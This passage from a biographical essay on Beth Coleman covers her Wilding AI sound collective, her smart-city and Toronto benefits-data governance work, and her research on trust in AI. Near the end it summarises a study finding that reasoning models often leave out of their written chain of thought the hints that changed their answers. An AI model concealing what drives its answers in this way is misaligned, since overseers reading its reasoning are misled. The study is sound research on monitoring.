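The show ran from 2 to 4 November 2023 at the university's Centre for Culture & Technology. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Beth Coleman Creates Octavia Butler AI* (2023) lists Google's artist programme, the Jackman Humanities Institute and the Canada Council for the Arts as funders. Google's money doesn't spoil the pictures, but it does mean that a major AI company helped fund work that argues for wild AI. The accompanying book, *Reality Was Whatever Happened*, came out on 1 October. K. Verlag lists essays and other contributions by Murphy, the physicist Lee Smolin, the architect Mitch McEwen and the artist JJJJJerome Ellis, and a conversation between Coleman and her editor, Etienne Turpin.

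Four months before the book appeared, Coleman gave *Teen Vogue* a much more conventional account of what was wrong with AI. Black Research Network's *BRN Director Beth Coleman shares thoughts on inclusivity and AI* (2023) quotes her as saying that most models are trained with too little "inclusivity or diversity". She recommended having a certain level of diversity in the room from the beginning, since systems like ChatGPT take a lot of people to build. In 2021 she had called this kind of correction insufficient, though never useless. Companies can act on it more easily than on a request for wildness, and it places responsibility on the people who choose the data, as her own art suggests it should.

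### Wilding AI

Coleman's phrase then became the name of the Wilding AI collective, which she founded with Maurice Jones, a curator and doctoral student at Concordia University in Montreal. The artist and scholar Romi Morrison led its early work with them. The Goethe-Institut's *Wilding AI* (2024), a page on a project that the German cultural institute funds, sets out the complaint behind it, that large generative models push words, pictures and sounds toward a "middle ground" that mirrors a statistical norm. The hundred portraits suggest a small correction, because a generator that fits its data well also reproduces the minority, in the same proportion as in the data. But systems can also narrow the range, and Imagen's uniform skin tones look like an example.

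The first public lab took place on 23 August 2024 at MUTEK, a festival of electronic music and digital art in Montreal. MUTEK's *LAB* (2024) presents it as a day for making AI wild "again", as it had been about five years earlier, when the models were full of glitches and artists enjoyed their mistakes. Wilding AI describes the technical work as guidelines for giving language models a memory. Software agents that controlled sound could build up a long-term memory, which the group turned into recipes and then into code and movement. A two-day lab followed in Mexico City in October.

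From 23 to 26 January 2025, the group worked at MONOM, a Berlin studio whose 4DSOUND system can place and move sounds around a room. CTM Festival, the lab's host, chose twelve acts from 75 applicants. The morning sessions were open to the public and covered storytelling with language models, then generated sound, then moving that sound through space. In the afternoons, the participants built prototypes. KMDI, a media design institute at the University of Toronto, reports that they turned written prompts into movement and performed in duos for an audience on the last day.

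The main work to come out of this is *Feral Frequencies*, which the collective finished during a two-week residency at the Université de Montréal. It played on 19 August 2025 through the 93 speakers of the dome at Montreal's Society for Arts and Technology, as MUTEK (2025) announced, and then at MONOM on 12 September. *FERAL FREQUENCIES by Wilding AI*, from the Paris music research institute IRCAM, explains that the group connected language models to Max and Ableton Live, two standard programs for electronic music. The models control settings such as the path of a sound in three dimensions, but they do not make the sound. Sounds can therefore move through the space, whereas at SoundLab's party in the Brooklyn Bridge anchorage, listeners changed the mix by walking.

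For Octavia Butler AI, Coleman chose the training pictures. In *Feral Frequencies*, the wildness comes instead from how the model is used, since a model trained on text now steers loudspeakers, a job hardly anyone would have designed it for. The collective speaks of misusing, hijacking or breaking media generators, which is a more practical approach for artists who can't afford to train a large model. It also leaves the model's training unchanged, along with any biases that came with it.

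Jones and Saunier (2025) recount the project up to the Berlin lab in *Wilding AI como creación-investigación colectiva*, published in the journal *Artnodes*. They call it an ongoing public experiment and argue that when artists work on AI together, they open spaces where people can challenge the dominant accounts of the technology and imagine others. Both are members of the group, so theirs is an insider's view. The labs do support the modest part of their argument, since musicians, dancers and programmers came and made things that the software's makers hadn't planned. It is harder to know whether the language model made the music wilder. IRCAM describes how the system works but doesn't compare it with sound paths that a composer drew by hand or left to chance, which composers were using long before language models. The group is still active. In *Wilding AI*, Zurich's arts university (ZHdK)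 announced a residency there for 21 to 26 September 2026, with two open studios and a performance at the end.

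## City data and trust in AI at Waterloo and Toronto

Alongside the case for wild AI, Coleman has spent more than a decade studying what people need before they can reasonably share their data with a city or rely on software that an institution runs.

### Waterloo and City as Platform

Coleman joined the English department at the University of Waterloo soon after leaving MIT. The department's chair lists her in the university's *Newsletter 2012 and 2013* as one of four colleagues who had arrived in new positions in those two years. She co-directed the Critical Media Lab and directed City as Platform, a research lab within the university's Games Institute. By 2016 she was associate professor of experimental digital media.

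The lab began with the complaint that companies had been using big data for more than a decade, much of it volunteered by people on social media, and had given those people little in return. In the University of Waterloo's *Smart cities*, an article from when the lab was new, Coleman argues that citizens have a right to this information. She liked apps that let drivers report potholes, because the driver acts and the city responds. She also wanted apps that drew on Facebook and Twitter posts, so that parents could see whether others in the neighbourhood were desperate for after-school care.

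The two examples differ in purpose. A driver reports a pothole to the city to get the road fixed. A parent who complains online about childcare is talking to friends, and may not want anyone to map the homes where children are alone in the afternoon. Coleman did not address this difference in her early remarks, but it became central to her later work in Toronto.

She was also interested in how a city feels to the people in it. In *Generative Mappings of New Data Publics*, an abstract for a web conference in Montreal, Coleman (2016) looked at apps that map a city through "small data" about people's moods and movements. She recast the user as a "player" exploring the "X-reality city", applying her term "X-reality" from *Hello Avatar* to urban space.

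The project *Making a Civic Smart City* best shows what she means by data and cities. A smart city uses sensors, networks and software to run its services, and in 2018 the idea was attracting a lot of money and suspicion in Canada. The federal government had put up $75 million for a competition, and Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, was planning a district on Toronto's waterfront. City as Platform worked on the project with Emerson College, Arizona State University and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, with funding from the Knight Foundation. The partners held a symposium at Harvard on 22 and 23 March 2018 for people from universities, governments and companies. In October they published a white paper and a toolkit that any town could use to run its own one-day workshop.

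The University of Waterloo's *Smart Cities engage people, not just technology* uses Boston's school buses to illustrate the problem. In 2017 an algorithm for running the buses efficiently produced a timetable in which some children would have started class at 7.15 a.m. Parents protested, and the school district dropped the plan before it took effect. The program had more or less met officials' goals of saving money and letting teenagers start later, but officials could have learned how the new times would affect families by asking them first.

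According to the University of Waterloo's *Virtual tool helps citizens and municipalities collaborate on urban planning*, the toolkit recommends five "plays" for organisations: embracing the smart city as a chance to highlight what matters locally, building partnerships with nearby universities, inviting public influence, questioning data, and designing for play and civic imagination. Questioning data means asking how, when and why to collect it. Coleman also wanted cities to pay for data literacy so that residents could take part in that discussion.

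Putting "embrace" before "question" is a little awkward, because a town that works through the plays in order has already half agreed to become smart. A group that took the "why" seriously could still decide against a sensor, and the organisers knew that a symposium at Harvard could not settle what a particular town needed. The University of Waterloo's *City as Platform Lab in Waterloo News* (2018) quotes them as saying that local workshops were meant to "ground-truth our general findings". They planned to hold some in Boston, Philadelphia and Detroit. The test of these workshops would be whether any of them changed what a city bought or collected.

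### Appointments in Toronto

Coleman has been on the University of Toronto's faculty since September 2019. She belongs to the Institute of Communication, Culture, Information and Technology (ICCIT), which teaches undergraduates at the Mississauga campus, and to the Faculty of Information, a graduate school whose students include future librarians, archivists and data specialists. She brought City as Platform with her. The University of Toronto Mississauga's *The current crisis and civic engagement* describes one of its projects, on the King Street Pilot, in which the city restricted cars on a busy downtown street to speed up the streetcars. She and her graduate students assessed the instruments that measured streetcar speeds and how many people were moving around. They also wanted to gauge how the public engaged with the new arrangement, which speed sensors can't measure.

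The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI & Trust Working Group*, which covers events up to May 2026, uses both titles for her, so her rank is still unclear. A recent promotion would explain the use of both.

She was the first director of the Black Research Network, which the university set up in 2021 to promote the work of Black scholars. It was the first network of its kind in Canada. The network also funds research, and in June 2026, after her time as director, it helped to fund five teams working on climate resilience, health and AI with the University of the West Indies. She now directs the Knowledge Media Design Institute, which does multidisciplinary research with support from the Faculty of Information.

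Coleman was also a senior visiting researcher with Google Brain, then one of the company's AI laboratories, and with its Responsible AI group. The Schwartz Reisman Institute dates the post to 2023–24, but it probably began earlier, because her Faculty of Information profile already described it as "continuing" before her Octavia Butler exhibition opened in November 2023. Her work at Google is less well documented than the art award the company gave her.

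The most important of these posts for her recent work is at the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, a University of Toronto institute that studies the social effects of technologies such as AI. The Black Research Network's *Beth Coleman named Schwartz Reisman Institute research lead* (6 September 2023) reported her appointment. She planned projects on how people and machine learning systems work together, on inclusive language in large language models, and on trust. She had already helped found the institute's Trusted Data Sharing group with Lisa Austin and David Lie, and that group produced her main work on Toronto's data.

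### Toronto's benefits data

In 2022 Toronto's council adopted the Digital Infrastructure Strategic Framework, a set of principles for the technology the city uses. Wray (2022) reports in *Toronto wants greater control over its digital destiny* that it covers sensors, cameras, broadband, software, algorithms and the data they collect. Early that year the city asked for researchers to work on data problems under the framework. Coleman responded with Anderson Wong, William Lim, the engineer Mark Fox and Madison Mackley, a graduate fellow at the institute.

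In *Policy and Practice in Data Governance and Sharing*, Coleman, Mackley and colleagues (2023) report on the information that Toronto uses to deliver income support and other benefits. They interviewed staff at the Human Services Integration project, the city office that tries to connect these services, and traced how data moves between city divisions and provincial agencies.

Suppose a mother on income support moves and gives her new address to the office that handles her childcare subsidy. The income-support office may use different software and still have her old address. A clerk may not be allowed to see both addresses, and one who can has to work out which is right. The mother may have to prove her address twice, or miss a payment. Each division decides for itself how to share data within provincial privacy law, and Fox points out in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The smart way to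 run smart cities* that divisions may even interpret the privacy rules differently.

Coleman and colleagues recommended that city divisions have access to one another's relevant data, within privacy law, and that the city set up a process for finding the most accurate version of a record. They found that data sharing was often improvised because no single agreement covered all the city's partners. To fix this, they wanted a governance policy and regularly reviewed service agreements that state who is responsible for what. They also asked for more money for tools, training and staff.

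Fox explains that under the sharing framework, the people involved in a process, such as deciding on a subsidy, first agree on its purpose, who takes part and which data it needs. They then share only that data and use it only for that purpose. The childcare office could pass on the mother's address so that her payments arrive, but nobody could search the same records to see who she lives with. This rule distinguishes the pothole report from the parent's complaint, which Coleman's early remarks at Waterloo did not do.

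The divisions would still govern the data themselves, under clearer agreements. This is practical because they already hold the data and are responsible for it under provincial law. But the evidence came from city staff, and none of the main recommendations gives people on benefits a say in what the data should be used for. That gap is surprising after *Making a Civic Smart City*, which told cities to invite public influence and take particular care over communities at risk. Officials could agree among themselves that detecting fraud is a legitimate purpose, and the framework would then help them share data for it.

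The City of Toronto's *Digital Infrastructure Strategic Framework* acknowledges that First Nations, Inuit and Métis people have historically been targets of surveillance. It promises more consultation with Indigenous communities and a separate framework for governing Indigenous data.

In December 2024 the city issued an *Information & Data Governance Policy*, broadly the kind of document Coleman and colleagues had asked for. It is uncertain whether their report influenced the policy. Fox had set a higher standard for success, which was for Toronto and several other cities around the world to adopt the team's template.

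### What it means to trust an AI system

Coleman discussed trust before she applied the word to AI. In the first months of COVID-19, she advised people to start with "authenticated sources", such as statements from the city or the federal government, and described the pandemic as a test of people's trust in one another and in the authorities. Her later account of AI also emphasizes institutions.

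At the Schwartz Reisman Institute she gathered a group of ten, most of them doctoral students and other early-career researchers, to find out what different disciplines mean by trust, and they disagreed. In the institute's *SRI working group investigating the concept of trust from across disciplinary perspectives*, Rachel Katz, who studies therapy chatbots, doubts that people can trust AI at all. Leo Huang, a psychologist, hopes people can have useful relationships with it. Davide Gentile, an engineer, studies trust because it may predict how much people rely on a system, especially when they are uncertain or vulnerable.

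Part of this disagreement is about what "trust" means. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust differs from reliance, since a person whose trust fails feels betrayed, not just disappointed. Kant's neighbours could rely on his daily walk to set their clocks, but he would not have betrayed them by sleeping in. Millions of people trust AI every day in the sense that they are willing to depend on it, but Katz has a strong case if trust means expecting someone to care about one's interests, because a chatbot may only be something to rely on.

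Coleman spoke about trust in AI at a roundtable in Paris on 11 February 2025, a side event of the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies. The Knowledge Media Design Institute's *Building Trust in AI* quotes her as saying that trust is "not an object but an ongoing negotiation". In her view, people keep reassessing whether to trust AI, and their trust depends less on the system's technical reliability than on how they see the institutions and individuals in charge of it. Matthew da Mota, one of her co-authors, distinguished the trustworthiness of a machine from the trust between people and the institutions that deploy it.

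According to the abstract of her 2025 talk in the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series*, people judge whether a system's outputs seem legitimate and whether they can trust its developer, the institution that deploys it and the administrators who manage its use. These judgments can differ. Suppose a city uses a program that handles 99 out of every 100 benefit claims correctly. In 100,000 claims it will make 1,000 mistakes, and the people affected need an official who can find the error and has the authority to correct it. A more accurate program would make fewer mistakes, but the people affected by the remaining ones would still need that official's help.

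This is a persuasive account of why accuracy isn't enough. The implications of the claim about perception are less clear, because people can be wrong about an institution. A company might win trust through good publicity, and a careful public office might lose it through one bad headline. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, not simply more trust. "Negotiation" also suggests that both sides can leave. Someone on income support usually can't, so she may rely on the city's software every month without trusting it.

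The white paper, *Trust in human–artificial intelligence interactions*, came out in 2026, though the group had expected to publish it in the summer of 2024. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Happening*, the paper treats trust in AI as a multidisciplinary challenge and not just a technical one. The paper compares how disciplines understand trust and derives six principles about how people build, maintain and lose it. This comparison is good evidence that engineers and philosophers use the word differently, but researchers would need to study benefit claimants or patients to learn how much each source of trust matters to them.

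Coleman also led a much larger working group, which met monthly from September 2025 to May 2026. Its 65 members worked in three clusters covering governance, law and rights, and communities and wellbeing. They included the security technologist Bruce Schneier and staff from Meta, the AI company Cohere and the Ontario government. Company staff know how firms make decisions about AI, though they also have an interest in the public trusting their employers. Some members met in Toronto for a workshop on 25 March 2026. Part of the group's funding came from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Research Program at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The group intends to produce case studies and a public report.

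### Visible reasoning, regulation and the next book

In her work on trust, Coleman returns to transparency, which she had already doubted in "Technology of the Surround". Reasoning models write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In the abstract for *Between Model and World*, a cancelled talk at UC Irvine, she observes that this "seems to be" a transparent view of how the model reaches its output, and asks what understanding such transparency gives people.

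Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Both models are old, but the result supports Coleman's use of "seems", because a reader could follow every step and still miss what had decided the answer. Chen and colleagues thought that reading the steps could catch some bad behaviour but not rule it out.

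Coleman then asks in her abstract what view of the world, if any, these systems contain. The experiment can't settle this because it compares answers with explanations and doesn't test what kind of understanding, if any, lies behind them.

Coleman's comments on regulation have mostly been about public institutions and shared standards. The Paris discussion covered treaties, laws, voluntary codes and technical standards as ways of shaping public trust, and she stressed that the matter is urgent as governments bring AI into their services. In her 2025 seminar she proposed to explore how countries could converge on standards for assessing AI risk. She has not said in these talks which rules she would make compulsory, and the accounts of them do not record any view of hers on catastrophic risk from AI.

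She is writing a book called *AI in the World: Perils and Possibilities of a General Purpose Technology*, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute still described as work in progress after the trust group's last meeting in May 2026. Economists use "general purpose technology" for inventions such as electricity that spread through most of an economy and change how other things work. The Faculty of Information's profile lists what may be the same book under an earlier title, *Imitation of Life: Generative AI in/as Society*.
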